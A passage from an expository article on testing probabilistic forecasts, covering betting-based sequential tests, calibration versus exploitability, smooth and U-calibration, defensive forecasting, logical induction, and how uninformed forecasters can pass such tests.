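| Kind of change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all cases | 77 cases | 27 cases |
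| Gradual, affecting all cases | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Spreading in three stages | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

ADWIN was faster than PITMonitor and had fewer false alarms (0.9%), so PITMonitor's main advantage is its guarantee, which ADWIN lacks for streams of unlimited length. Four of the other detectors show why a guarantee is useful, since each raised a false alarm in about 90% of streams or more with its default settings.

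PITMonitor doesn't show whether calibration has improved or worsened, and it doesn't flag a model that is consistently wrong. It is also slow to detect a change after a long stable period. It ranks each new case against the earlier ones, which come to include cases from after the change, so the evidence of the change fades. An operator who also wants to know whether the forecasts were good in the first place needs an additional test, like the one from Arnold and colleagues.

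### Forecasts that resolve late and overlap

The basic protocol assumes each outcome is known before the next bet. But a central bank that issues a year-ahead inflation forecast every month always has 12 forecasts awaiting outcomes, and a single oil shock could make them all wrong. If the bettor multiplied its gains across all 12, it would treat that one shock as 12 separate pieces of evidence against the forecaster.

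Arnold and colleagues avoid this by dividing the forecasts into 12 series, one for each calendar month. Each January forecast resolves before the next January forecast is made, so a separate bettor can trade on each series in the usual way. The evaluator then averages the highest capital each bettor has reached. Because news about one series can reveal how another will turn out, Ville's inequality doesn't apply directly to this average, and the evaluator must raise the threshold by a factor of e × ln h, where e is about 2.718 and h is the number of series. The threshold of 20 becomes about 60 for forecasts three months ahead and 135 for 12 months ahead. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses the same correction factor for forecasts of several quantities at once.

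*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied this method to forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One of its models summarised about 20 economic series in a few common trends. For that model's one-month US forecasts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.97, which suggests no problem. But the bettor's capital had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the forecasts were too wide. The forecasts later became too narrow, and the two errors largely cancelled over the full period. In the euro area, the same model's one-month forecasts had a p-value of 0.815, but the bettor's capital rose to about 10 million after inflation surged in 2022.

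The bettor was less successful over longer horizons. The euro area had only 175 months of forecasts to test, so each of the 12 series had fewer than 15 forecasts. For a simple US model that expects inflation to stay where it is, the conventional test gave p-values of 0.001 to 0.005 at longer horizons, while the bettor's evidence against the model weakened as the horizon grew. Grob and colleagues attribute such results to the bettor's loss of power. Another possible reason is that the conventional test's p-values are too small, because it assumes independent outcomes and the outcomes of overlapping forecasts aren't independent.

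If the forecaster updates its probabilities, the bettor doesn't have to wait for the outcome to profit. In the protocol of *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023), the bettor sells its contracts at the forecaster's new prices in the next round and then bets again. For example, it could buy contracts on the rate of colds in 2040 at 7 cents and sell them a month later at the AI forecaster's new price. Correct forecasts should change only in response to news, so a bettor that can predict the next revision has found an error years before 2040. But it can't profit this way from a forecaster that gives 7% every month, however wrong that is.

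### When the bettor doesn't win

Being able to stop at any time makes errors somewhat harder to detect. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that betting tests often have considerably less power than a test designed for a fixed maximum number of observations. On topic A, a conventional test that uses exactly 24 questions detects the error 79% of the time. A bettor that knows the pattern has a 63% chance of reaching 20 within 24 questions and needs 34 to raise this to 80%, though it may finish after 12.

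Better bets can't remove all of this disadvantage. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that when there is just one known alternative to the forecasts, well-chosen bets do as well as the wider family of tests based on e-values. The remaining disadvantage comes from being able to stop early. If the bettor has to guess the alternative, its mistakes add to the disadvantage, so an evaluator who uses a poor bettor will miss most of a bad forecaster's faults.

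The bettor's failure to reach 20 is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are good. The bettor may have lacked a relevant feature or learned a bias that later reversed. There may also have been too few outcomes. With 100 questions, a bettor that knows the true rate will almost always reach 20 against a forecast of 70% if that rate is 90%, but will rarely do so if it is 75%. Anyone who cites an unsuccessful bettor in a forecaster's favour should say what information the bettor had, how it chose its stakes, and how large an error it would probably have detected.

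## Where calibration and unexploitability agree and where they part

Whether a bettor can profit from a forecaster depends on which bets the bettor may place, just as calibration depends on which groups of questions an evaluator checks. Derr and Williamson use their betting game to show that these two limits are equivalent. A forecaster can meet one standard and fail the other when the limits don't match, for example when an evaluator checks calibration over all questions together but the bettor can see each question's topic, or when the bettor has to pay fees.

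### One test in two forms

The game follows the betting protocol in the previous section, except that the gambler starts with nothing, can go into debt, and cares only about its total gain at the end. The rounds can take place all at once. The third player, nature, stands for whatever decides the outcomes. It can be random, hostile to the forecaster, or friendly to it, as when a forecast of a bank run helps to cause one.

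As the first section showed, a gambler who buys one contract on every question in a group S gains, per contract, the group's average outcome minus its average forecast. A gambler who sells instead gets the opposite result. The forecasts are therefore calibrated on S within α exactly when neither gambler gains more than α per contract. Each group needs its own pair of gamblers, so checking ordinary calibration at the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 takes 202 gamblers, and checking multicalibration at those percentages over 100 subsets takes 20,200.

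An evaluator can also compare the forecaster's score with a rival's. The forecaster's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds the rival's. If the rival's forecast is e, the regret on one question under the Brier score is

(y − P)² − (y − e)² = 2(e − P) × (y − (P + e)/2).

The right-hand side is also the gambler's gain from buying 2(e − P) contracts at a price halfway between the two forecasts. If the forecaster gives 70% and the rival gives 90%, the gambler buys 0.4 of a contract at 0.80, even though the rules would let it buy at 0.70.

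The gambler overpays less when the rival's forecast is closer to the forecaster's. If the rival forecasts 70.2%, the price is only 0.701. The stake is then 0.004 of a contract, but the gambler can repeat the bet 250 times to stake a full one. A regret test can therefore approximate a calibration test as closely as desired, but it can't match one exactly because the stake is zero when the two forecasts are equal.

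Derr and Williamson prove this approximate equivalence for a much wider class of forecasts, including forecasts of an average such as next month's mean rainfall. Their result is qualitative, so it doesn't give the amount of regret for a given calibration error. It also doesn't give a general method for finding the rival that corresponds to a particular group.

Each standard is thus only as strong as the subsets or bettors it allows. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) draws a similar parallel with outcome indistinguishability, where the information a bettor uses to set a stake corresponds to the access a distinguisher has.

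Derr and Williamson also consider forecasters that may announce a range of probabilities. The gambler may then place only bets that look fair or unfavourable to the gambler under every probability in the range. A forecaster that always announces "between 0% and 100%" will therefore never lose money to anyone, but its forecasts are useless.

The sensible choice can also depend on when an opponent learns something. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007), someone knows that an event has a probability of two thirds and is about to see a clue, but has no idea how the clue relates to the event. A wrong guess means a loss of 1. If an opposing bookie must fix the relationship before the clue appears, the safest policy is to ignore the clue and guess "yes", for an expected loss of 1/3. If the bookie can wait until the clue has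 appeared, the safest policy is to toss a coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. The paper also shows that insisting on calibration can rule out the decision with the best worst case.

### What a better forecast earns

A bettor who trades at P instead of the halfway price saves (e − P)/2 on each of its 2(e − P) contracts, or (e − P)² in all. Adding this saving to the regret gives the bettor's profit:

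2(e − P)(y − P) = [(y − P)² − (y − e)²] + (e − P)².

The term in square brackets is the bettor's advantage on the Brier score. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the price and is never negative. The identity holds for each outcome, not just on average, as the table shows for the 1,000 questions at 70%. The bettor forecasts 90% on topic A and 50% on topic B, so it buys 0.4 of a contract on each A question and sells 0.4 on each B question.

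| Topic and outcome | Questions | Brier advantage per question | Bonus per question | Profit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, event happens | 450 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| A, event does not happen | 50 | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.28 |
| B, event happens | 250 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| B, event does not happen | 250 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Total over all questions | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The total of 80 is 0.4 times the 200 that the bettor made earlier by trading whole contracts.

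*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this identity for every proper scoring rule, with a different formula for the stake for each. A bettor who is more accurate than the price can therefore always make an expected profit if trading is free and doesn't move the price.

The converse is false. In one of their examples, an event has a probability of 60%, the market price is 0.50 and the bettor's forecast is 90%. The bettor is much less accurate than the market, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against 0.25. But it buys 0.8 of a contract at 0.50, and each contract is worth 0.60 on average, so its expected profit is 0.08. The bonus of 0.16 outweighs the Brier disadvantage of 0.08. To make an expected profit on a single question, the bettor only needs a forecast on the same side of the price as the true probability. A profitable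 bettor has therefore found an error in the forecasts, but it may be a poor replacement for the forecaster.

Over many questions, the size of the stakes also matters. Suppose the price is always 0.50. On 10 questions the bettor says 90%, which is the real probability, and on 90 questions it says 52% when the real probability is 40%. Its average Brier score is still better than the market's. If it trades one contract on every question, on average it gains 4 in total on the first kind and loses 9 on the second. If it instead trades 2(e − P) contracts, where e is its estimate and P is the price, it gains 3.20 and loses only 0.36, because it bets little where it barely disagrees with the price.

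The Kelly stakes from the previous section don't have this guarantee, because they maximise growth only if the bettor's own probabilities are right. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor's forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Real probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Both forecasts are very inaccurate, but the bettor's is slightly closer to the truth. Kelly stakes would still lose 28% of the bettor's capital on average, while stakes of twice the difference between forecast and price have an expected profit of 0.14. Gu and colleagues prove that any strategy that guarantees a profit whenever the bettor has the better score must be essentially the same as the second, apart from its scale. With only two outcomes, this means the bettor buys when the price is below their forecast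 and sells when it is above.

The bonus also depends on how the market works. Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that raises the price as someone buys. If a purchase of 2(e − P) contracts pushes the price steadily from P to e, the bettor pays, on average, the price halfway between them, and the bonus disappears. The bettor in the 90% example would pay an average of 0.70 for contracts worth 0.60 and lose 0.08, which equals its Brier disadvantage. In such a market, a bettor expects to profit exactly when it is more accurate than the price. The largest exchanges, including Kalshi and Polymarket, instead match buyers with sellers, and AI agents that were more accurate than the prices there have still lost money.

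### Calibrated overall, exploitable on a subset

The forecaster that gives 70% on all 1,000 questions is the simplest example of one that is calibrated but loses money to a bettor. The bettor makes a profit of 100 on each topic, but only the managers on topic A waste money by relying on the forecasts, because those on topic B should pay for the backup plan with or without the error. The bettor's profit measures how far off the forecasts are, but not the harm they do, which depends on whose decisions the errors change.

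The people harmed can be a small minority. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. Suppose it gives a 10% risk to 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 fall ill. Only 200 patients have the history, and 60 of them (30%) fall ill. Among the other 9,800, the rate is 9.6%, close to the forecast. A bettor who knows the histories can make 0.20 per contract on the 200 patients, but this averages only 0.004 per patient over the whole population, which is small enough to pass many share-weighted tests. If doctors treat only patients whose forecast risk is above 20%, all 200 go untreated even though 30% of them fall ill.

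Overall calibration also stops protecting users once other people can choose which forecasts to act on. An insurer relying on the 70% forecasts might charge 0.30 for cover that pays 1 if the event doesn't happen. If everyone buys, the insurer collects 300 and pays out 300. But managers who know the record by topic will buy only on topic B, exploiting the forecasts as the bettor does, and the insurer will collect 150 and pay out 250. Someone who applies the same forecasts to all 1,000 questions, with no selection by anybody, can at least rely on the total.

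### Miscalibrated, with nothing to win

Conversely, a forecaster that no bettor can exploit can have a large measured calibration error. Suppose it forecasts 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, shifting each forecast up or down from 50% by a different random amount of up to 0.1 percentage points. As with the honest expert described earlier, no number repeats, so the measured calibration error is large (about 0.5) whatever the quality of the forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that negligible random changes can have this effect.

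This is compatible with Gopalan and Hu's result that calibration error is the most a bettor can gain per question if it sees only the forecast and trades at most one contract. On a finite record, the best betting rule is one that somebody could pick only after seeing the outcomes, such as "buy at 50.013% and sell at 50.027%". That rule would have made about 0.50 per question on the old tosses, but it is useless for the next 1,000 because the forecasts will be different. A bettor who knows that the coin is fair can buy below 50% and sell above it, but will make less than 0.001 per contract.

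The measurement is at fault here, and rounding the forecasts to whole percentages would fix it. Trading costs, by contrast, can hide a real error. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 69% of the time, and a bettor can buy at 0.72 and sell at 0.68. Selling brings in 0.68 and costs 0.69 on average, so a bettor who correctly judges the forecast too high still loses money by selling. In Gu and colleagues' extension of their strategy to such markets, the bettor buys only if its own forecast is above the buying price, sells only if it is below the selling price, and otherwise doesn't trade.

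The one-point error changes a single decision only if the user's threshold lies between 69% and 70%, and the loss is then less than 0.01. But a bank that uses the 70% figure to predict repayments on a million loans will have 10,000 more defaults than it planned for. The absence of profitable bets in a real market therefore shows only that the error is smaller than the cost of trading, a limit that may be far too loose for a large user.

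### Sharp and smooth bettors

Some errors are easy to exploit, but only by a bettor who reacts sharply to small changes in the forecast. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster says 49% for each one that happens and 51% for each one that doesn't. Anyone who knows the pattern can buy at 0.49, sell at 0.51, and win 0.51 every time.

A smooth bettor can't do this, because its stake can't change by more than the forecast does. Between 49% and 51%, the stake can change by only 0.02 of a contract. At best, the bettor buys 0.01 at the lower forecast and sells 0.01 at the higher one, gaining 0.0051 per question. The table compares this forecaster with two others. The last column gives the average loss of a user who acts when the forecast is above 50% and loses 0.5 for each mistake.

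| Forecast before events | Forecast before non-events | Calibration error | Sharp bettor's gain | Smooth bettor's gain | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.0049 | 0 |
| 49% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.0051 | 0.50 |

Smooth calibration, which allows only smooth bettors, treats all three forecasters as nearly perfect. For the user, the second is ideal, but the third leads to the wrong decision every time. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, 2025) argues that, in general, forecasts with a low smooth calibration error may still be untrustworthy for making decisions because people switch abruptly from one action to another.

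Users can protect themselves by adding random noise to a forecast before acting on it, which in effect makes them smooth bettors. Suppose the user in the table shifts each forecast by a random amount of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. With the third forecaster, the user now acts before 45% of events and 55% of non-events, and the average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.275, slightly worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the forecasts. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that smooth calibration provides some of the guarantees of omniprediction when users add such noise.

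With this protection, the second forecaster's user would also end up with a loss, of 0.225 instead of zero. More noise protects better against reversed forecasts but leads to more mistakes when the forecasts are good. Because of this trade-off, a smooth calibration error of ε guarantees only that the user's regret is of order √ε, as Gopalan and Hu report. An error of 0.01 could thus mean a regret of about 0.1. Hartline finds that forecasters designed from the start for decision-makers have better guarantees than those repaired with noise.

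The third forecaster is an artificial example. A sharp bettor who suspected the pattern and staked everything each time would multiply its capital more than 20-fold in five questions, enough to reject the forecasts by Ville's inequality. Smooth tests ignore meaningless differences in the last decimal places, which makes them more reliable on short records. An evaluator who uses one should also check for reversals near the thresholds that matter to users.

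### No user regrets following the forecasts (U-calibration)

The second forecaster in the table has a calibration error of 0.49, but nobody is worse off for following it than for ignoring it. Such a forecaster can pass U-calibration, a standard that Kleinberg and colleagues introduced. A user's regret is how much more they lose by following the forecasts than by always acting on the event's overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret of any user whose payoffs lie within fixed limits. A forecaster does well if this error becomes negligible per question as the record grows.

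A forecaster with a better Brier score can still lead some users to larger losses. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of the events happen, and a forecaster that always says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast is above 10%, and loses 0.1 by acting needlessly and 0.9 by failing to act when the event happens. With a constant forecast of 50%, this user always acts and loses 0.05 per question on average. Following the forecaster with the better Brier score doubles the average loss to 0.10, mostly because of events that happened after it gave them a 0% chance.

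An evaluator can check for such regrets by considering only users who choose between two actions at some probability threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the largest regret of any user is at most twice the largest regret among these users. In terms of the Murphy curves described earlier, the forecaster's curve should never be much higher than the curve for a constant forecast at the base rate.

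Calibration guarantees U-calibration, because no user's regret can exceed four times the calibration error if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The reverse doesn't hold, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with forecasts much like the second forecaster's. Moving each forecast slightly from 50% towards the actual outcome can't hurt any user, no matter how much it raises the calibration error.

U-calibration only requires forecasts to be at least as useful as the base rate, so a forecaster can satisfy every user in this sense and still lose money to a bettor. The forecaster that gives 51% before events and 49% before non-events loses 0.49 per contract to a sharp bettor. The one that always gives 70% has no U-calibration error, because 70% is the overall frequency, but a bettor who can see the topics makes 0.20 per contract.

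Calibration decision loss uses a stricter comparison that also lets the user reinterpret each forecast. Someone with a threshold of 80% never acts on a forecast of 51%, so they lose 0.2 each time the event happens, or 0.10 per question on average. Acting on the base rate would be no better, so this user has no regret under U-calibration. But a user who had learned to treat 51% as "yes" would lose nothing. Foster and Hart prove that, under this stricter comparison, calibration is equivalent to having no regret for every user with bounded payoffs. Calibration and U-calibration therefore disagree because they compare the user's choices with different alternatives.

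The weaker comparison makes forecasting easier when questions arrive one at a time. Even with the worst possible sequence of outcomes, a forecaster can keep every user's expected regret to the order of √T over T questions. No method can achieve this for calibration error. Ignoring constants, the regret bound averages about 0.03 per question after 1,000 questions and 0.001 after a million.

The early methods achieved this by making erratic forecasts, as *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose the original algorithm must forecast a million questions and the event never happens. On each of roughly the first 1,000 questions after the opening one, it has at least a 12% chance of announcing 100%, so it makes about 119 or more such forecasts on average. The algorithm randomises so that an adversary can't steer it to the wrong side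 of some user's threshold, but it adds the same amount of noise even when there is no sign of an adversary.

Frongillo and colleagues instead forecast the frequency so far and add noise that shrinks as the record grows. For yes-or-no events, the noise on question t has a variance of about 1/t, which is added to the expected Brier score for that question. Over a million questions, the noise therefore raises the total expected score by about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or roughly 14, ignoring constants. Every user's regret over T questions is still at most on the order of √T.

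Speed alone is no longer a strong reason to prefer U-calibration, though, because Gopalan and Hu report a method that keeps calibration decision loss to almost the same rate. U-calibration is still easier to check, because an evaluator can compute it from a record of forecasts and outcomes without sorting them into bins.

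## Forecasters built to leave no profitable bet

The online methods for U-calibration keep every user's regret low on any sequence of outcomes, without using any knowledge of the subject. Similar methods exist for calibration and for many betting tests. If a forecaster can pass a test just by tracking past forecasts and outcomes, passing is poor evidence of knowledge. It therefore matters how soon the forecaster must receive the outcomes and how much information about the test it needs to pass this way.

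### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Bayesians call a forecaster coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability and it updates them by those laws as it learns more. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of its own long-run calibration. Suppose it forecasts rain every day and learns each outcome before the next forecast. An evaluator selects days using any rule that decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the gap between its average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

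The proof adds up the forecaster's errors (outcome minus forecast) on the selected days, dividing the i-th error by i. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each term has an expected value of zero and a variance of at most 1/(4i²). The variances add up to no more than ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so the running total must converge. If the errors kept averaging 0.1, the total after n selected days would grow like 0.1 × ln n, without limit.

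The forecaster has to see the outcomes as it goes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it regards them as independent. For example, a forecaster that gives 50% to each of 1,000 events that all depend on one election expects all or none of them to happen, rather than half.

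Dawid found the theorem troubling. If events given 30% have happened 20% of the time, it seems sensible to read the next 30% as 20%. But the forecaster already knew that record when it said 30%, so it can't make the correction without being incoherent. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as provisional, like a diagnostic program that they would modify or discard once it failed. He accepted that this breaks the rules of coherence. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee much. Someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and no others is coherent but will soon be wrong.

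Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, but he didn't rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can be. Suppose each event's probability depends on its forecast, P. If P is 50% or less, the event's probability is 50 percentage points higher than P, and otherwise it is 1 − P. The probability then never equals the forecast. For example, events forecast at 30% happen 80% of the time, and events forecast at 70% happen 30% of the time.

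*Defensive forecasting* credits Dawid with a simpler sequence that defeats any method that doesn't randomise. In this sequence, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, and a bettor who knows the rule gains at least 0.50 per contract.

### Calibration by drawing forecasts at random

Nature can do this only if it knows the forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster who randomizes its forecasts can be calibrated on any sequence, without knowing the process behind it.

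*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a zero-sum game in which the forecaster tries to minimise its calibration error and nature tries to maximise it. The forecaster may use only the numbers 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomisation, the forecaster could work out the probability of each event and round it to the nearest permitted number. Its calibration error would then be small over a long enough record. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, implies that the order of announcement makes no difference in such a game as long as both players may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that keeps its calibration error just as small whatever strategy nature uses.

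The proof shows that this strategy exists but not how to find it in practice. With 11 permitted forecasts and only ten questions, the forecaster has 11¹⁰²³ non-random strategies to mix. Later methods are far simpler. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes one that chooses each forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors.

For example, suppose that among events forecast at 50%, two more have happened than the forecasts implied, while among those forecast at 60%, one fewer has. The accumulated errors are +2 and −1. The forecaster now says 50% with probability 1/3 and 60% with probability 2/3. To see whether the new error will add to the old ones, multiply the two together and average over the random draw:

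- If the event happens, the average is 1/3 × 2 × 0.5 + 2/3 × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.067.
- If it does not, the average is 1/3 × 2 × (−0.5) + 2/3 × (−1) × (−0.6) = 0.067.

The result is the same either way, so the choice of outcome can't make the errors accumulate. The small remainder comes from the 10-point gap between the two forecasts. If the forecasts were 50% and 51%, the remainder would be 0.0067.

Some error is unavoidable if the gaps between permitted forecasts never shrink. V'yugin (2008) proved in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that if permitted forecasts are always at least Δ apart, nature can keep the average error at 0.25Δ or more, either on forecasts above 50% or on the rest. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly matters in practice.

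Keeping the random draw secret matters more. If the drawn number becomes public before the outcome, someone who can influence the event can respond to it, and the guarantee fails. This is a risk for events that a forecast can affect, such as a bank run, but not for rain. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that researchers usually assume an adversary who sees everything except the forecaster's random draws. The forecaster can't avoid the problem by announcing the average of its possible draws, because that would again be a method without randomness, as Mannor and Stoltz (2010) point out in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*.

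### Choosing the price at which the bettor stakes nothing

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer found a method that needs no secrecy. In *Defensive forecasting*, they change the order of moves in the betting protocol. Before each forecast, the bettor announces how many contracts it would buy or sell at every possible price, and its stake must vary continuously with the price. The forecaster then picks a price as follows:

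- If the bettor would stake nothing at some price, the forecaster announces that price.
- If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster says 100%, so a contract costs 1 and can't pay more than that.
- If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0%, so a seller receives nothing.

A continuous stake can't change from buying to selling without passing through zero, so one of these cases always applies and the bettor's capital never grows, whatever the outcome.

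Here is one round against a bettor that looks for calibration errors. The forecaster has said 60% on ten questions, of which eight came true, and 80% on another ten, of which seven came true. The accumulated errors are 8 − 6 = +2 and 7 − 8 = −1. The bettor expects nearby forecasts to err in the same direction, so at a price p it stakes

2 × (closeness of p to 60%) − 1 × (closeness of p to 80%).

Closeness is 1 when the two numbers are equal and falls steadily to 0 when they are 20 points apart.

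| Price | Bettor's stake |
|---|---|
| 60% | Buys 2 contracts |
| 65% | Buys 1.25 |
| 70% | Buys 0.5 |
| 73.3% | None |
| 75% | Sells 0.25 |
| 80% | Sells 1 |

The forecaster announces 73.3%, and the bettor gains nothing. If the event happens, the forecaster's record at 73.3% shows an error of +0.267, and the bettor would then buy at 73.3%. The next price at which the bettor stakes nothing is 75.0% if the event happens and 69.4% if it doesn't.

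The forecaster chose its number without estimating how likely the event is. It could equally well have forecast 20%, because it has no track record near 20% and the bettor would stake nothing there either.

Vovk and colleagues tried a version with a bell-shaped measure of closeness on 1,000 simulated coin tosses. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of heads. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began and rose again once the ones began, but paused around 50% on the way up.

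In Dawid's sequence, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Against this sequence, the forecasts converge to 50% but are still on the wrong side every time, like those of the earlier forecaster that said 49% before events and 51% before non-events, so only a sharp bettor could profit much. Adding a small random shift to each forecast defeats sharp bettors too, if the shift stays secret until the outcome, because their average stake then varies smoothly with the intended price. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) uses this kind of smoothing to derive the randomised method from the continuous one.

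### The case for correcting past mistakes

In a sense, these methods don't forecast anything. Foster and Hart suggest calling them "backcasting" because they only ensure that the record of past forecasts passes a test. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) accepts that description but argues that the methods are valuable, provided the test is demanding.

The defensive method can pass an undemanding test with absurd forecasts. Suppose the evaluator checks only that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of the event. The method then forecasts 0% on the first question, and after that forecasts 100% if the event happened last time and 0% if it didn't. After T questions, its average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency, which is nearly the best that any method can guarantee. If it rains on day one and every second day after that, this forecaster passes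 the test even though it is wrong every day and has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Forecasts of ranges can be just as uninformative. If an evaluator asks for upper limits that hold 90% of the time, the method meets that target without using any data on outcomes, by giving the highest possible value on nine days out of ten and the lowest on the other.

A better test gives a more useful forecaster. If the bettor's stakes depend on the topic, for example, the forecaster has to correct its errors on each topic. It can meet several requirements at once by facing a bettor that combines their tests. For smooth calibration, Perdomo and Recht show that the total error after T questions is at most √(2T), so the average error per question is at most 0.045 after 1,000 questions and 0.0045 after 100,000. The forecaster needs little computation, since it can find the right price by repeatedly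 halving an interval. Farina and Perdomo recently extended the approach to forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as the next word in a text, again without assuming that true probabilities exist.

The forecaster can also learn from rivals. If it sees the forecasts of N others before giving its own, one version of the method keeps its average Brier score over T questions no more than ln N/(2T) above the best rival's. With 100 rivals and 1,000 questions, that margin is 0.0023. If one rival is right on each topic and scores 0.17, the forecaster will score 0.1723 or better, even though it can't tell in advance which rival to trust. But if all 100 score 0.25, the guarantee is only 0.2523. Perdomo and Recht stress that a forecast is only as good as the baseline it competes with, and that no algorithm can guarantee that a baseline that fitted past data will continue to fit.

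Calibration is also useful for communication, even when it is not evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose old sales forecasts were miscalibrated, so the team that placed orders had learned to buy more than the forecasts suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

### Logical induction

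Defensive forecasting protects against one betting rule at a time, or against a chosen combination of rules. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a forecaster that is protected against every betting strategy a reasonably fast computer program could carry out. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of π is a 7. That claim is already true or false, but someone without time to calculate the digit might sensibly give it a 10% probability.

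*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the idea with a market in contracts on such claims, where the forecaster sets new prices each day. A trader is a program that decides what to trade each day and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The forecaster is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

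The forecaster consists largely of its own opponents:

1. List all the traders. On each day, simulate the ones reached so far, and stop any trader from losing more than a fixed budget.
2. Combine them into one large firm, in which each trader has a positive weight and the weights shrink quickly down the list.
3. Find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing from its trades, however the claims turn out. The permitted gain is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on.

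The last step works much as in defensive forecasting. The traders' stakes must vary continuously with the prices, so there are always prices that limit the firm's gain to 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on, for a total of at most 1. The other traders' losses are limited, so if any one trader made unlimited profits, the firm would too. Therefore, no trader can make unlimited profits.

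Calibration follows because a trader could profit from any lasting error. If claims priced at 70% kept turning out true 90% of the time, a simple program could profit by buying them all. *Logical Induction* shows that the average error on such a group of claims converges to zero if the forecaster learns the answer to each claim before the next one in the group comes up. Without such timely feedback, the paper shows only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and it may grow in between.

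These results don't show how good the prices are on any particular day. A trader with a weight of one in a million could make roughly a million dollars before the limit on the firm affected it. The forecaster would still meet the criterion if someone replaced its prices on the first billion days with nonsense, because traders could make only limited profits in that time. The construction also takes far more computing time than the traders it defeats. Logical induction is therefore useful as a theory of what good reasoning under limited computation could look like, but a buyer with 1,000 resolved questions can't use the criterion to accept or reject a forecaster.

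### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that calibration is one of many tests a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a test is scored after a fixed number of questions, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then some random forecasting method that uses no knowledge of the subject also passes at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

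Foster and Vohra present the same argument as for calibration. If the forecaster knew the probabilities nature would use, it could repeat them and pass. By a minimax theorem, it then has a randomized strategy that does as well without knowing them.

A test with a single question helps explain the result. The test must pass a forecast of 50% whatever the outcome, because otherwise a forecaster who rightly said 50% would fail at least half the time. Someone who knows nothing can therefore always pass by saying 50%. With more questions, the test can detect more, but the ignorant forecaster can also adjust to more outcomes.

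The theorem applies to the betting tests described earlier. By Ville's inequality, a correct forecaster keeps the bettor's capital below 20 with probability at least 95%. An ignorant forecaster who knows the bettor's rule can do the same over any fixed number of questions. If the rule is continuous, the ignorant forecaster can stop the bettor from gaining anything.

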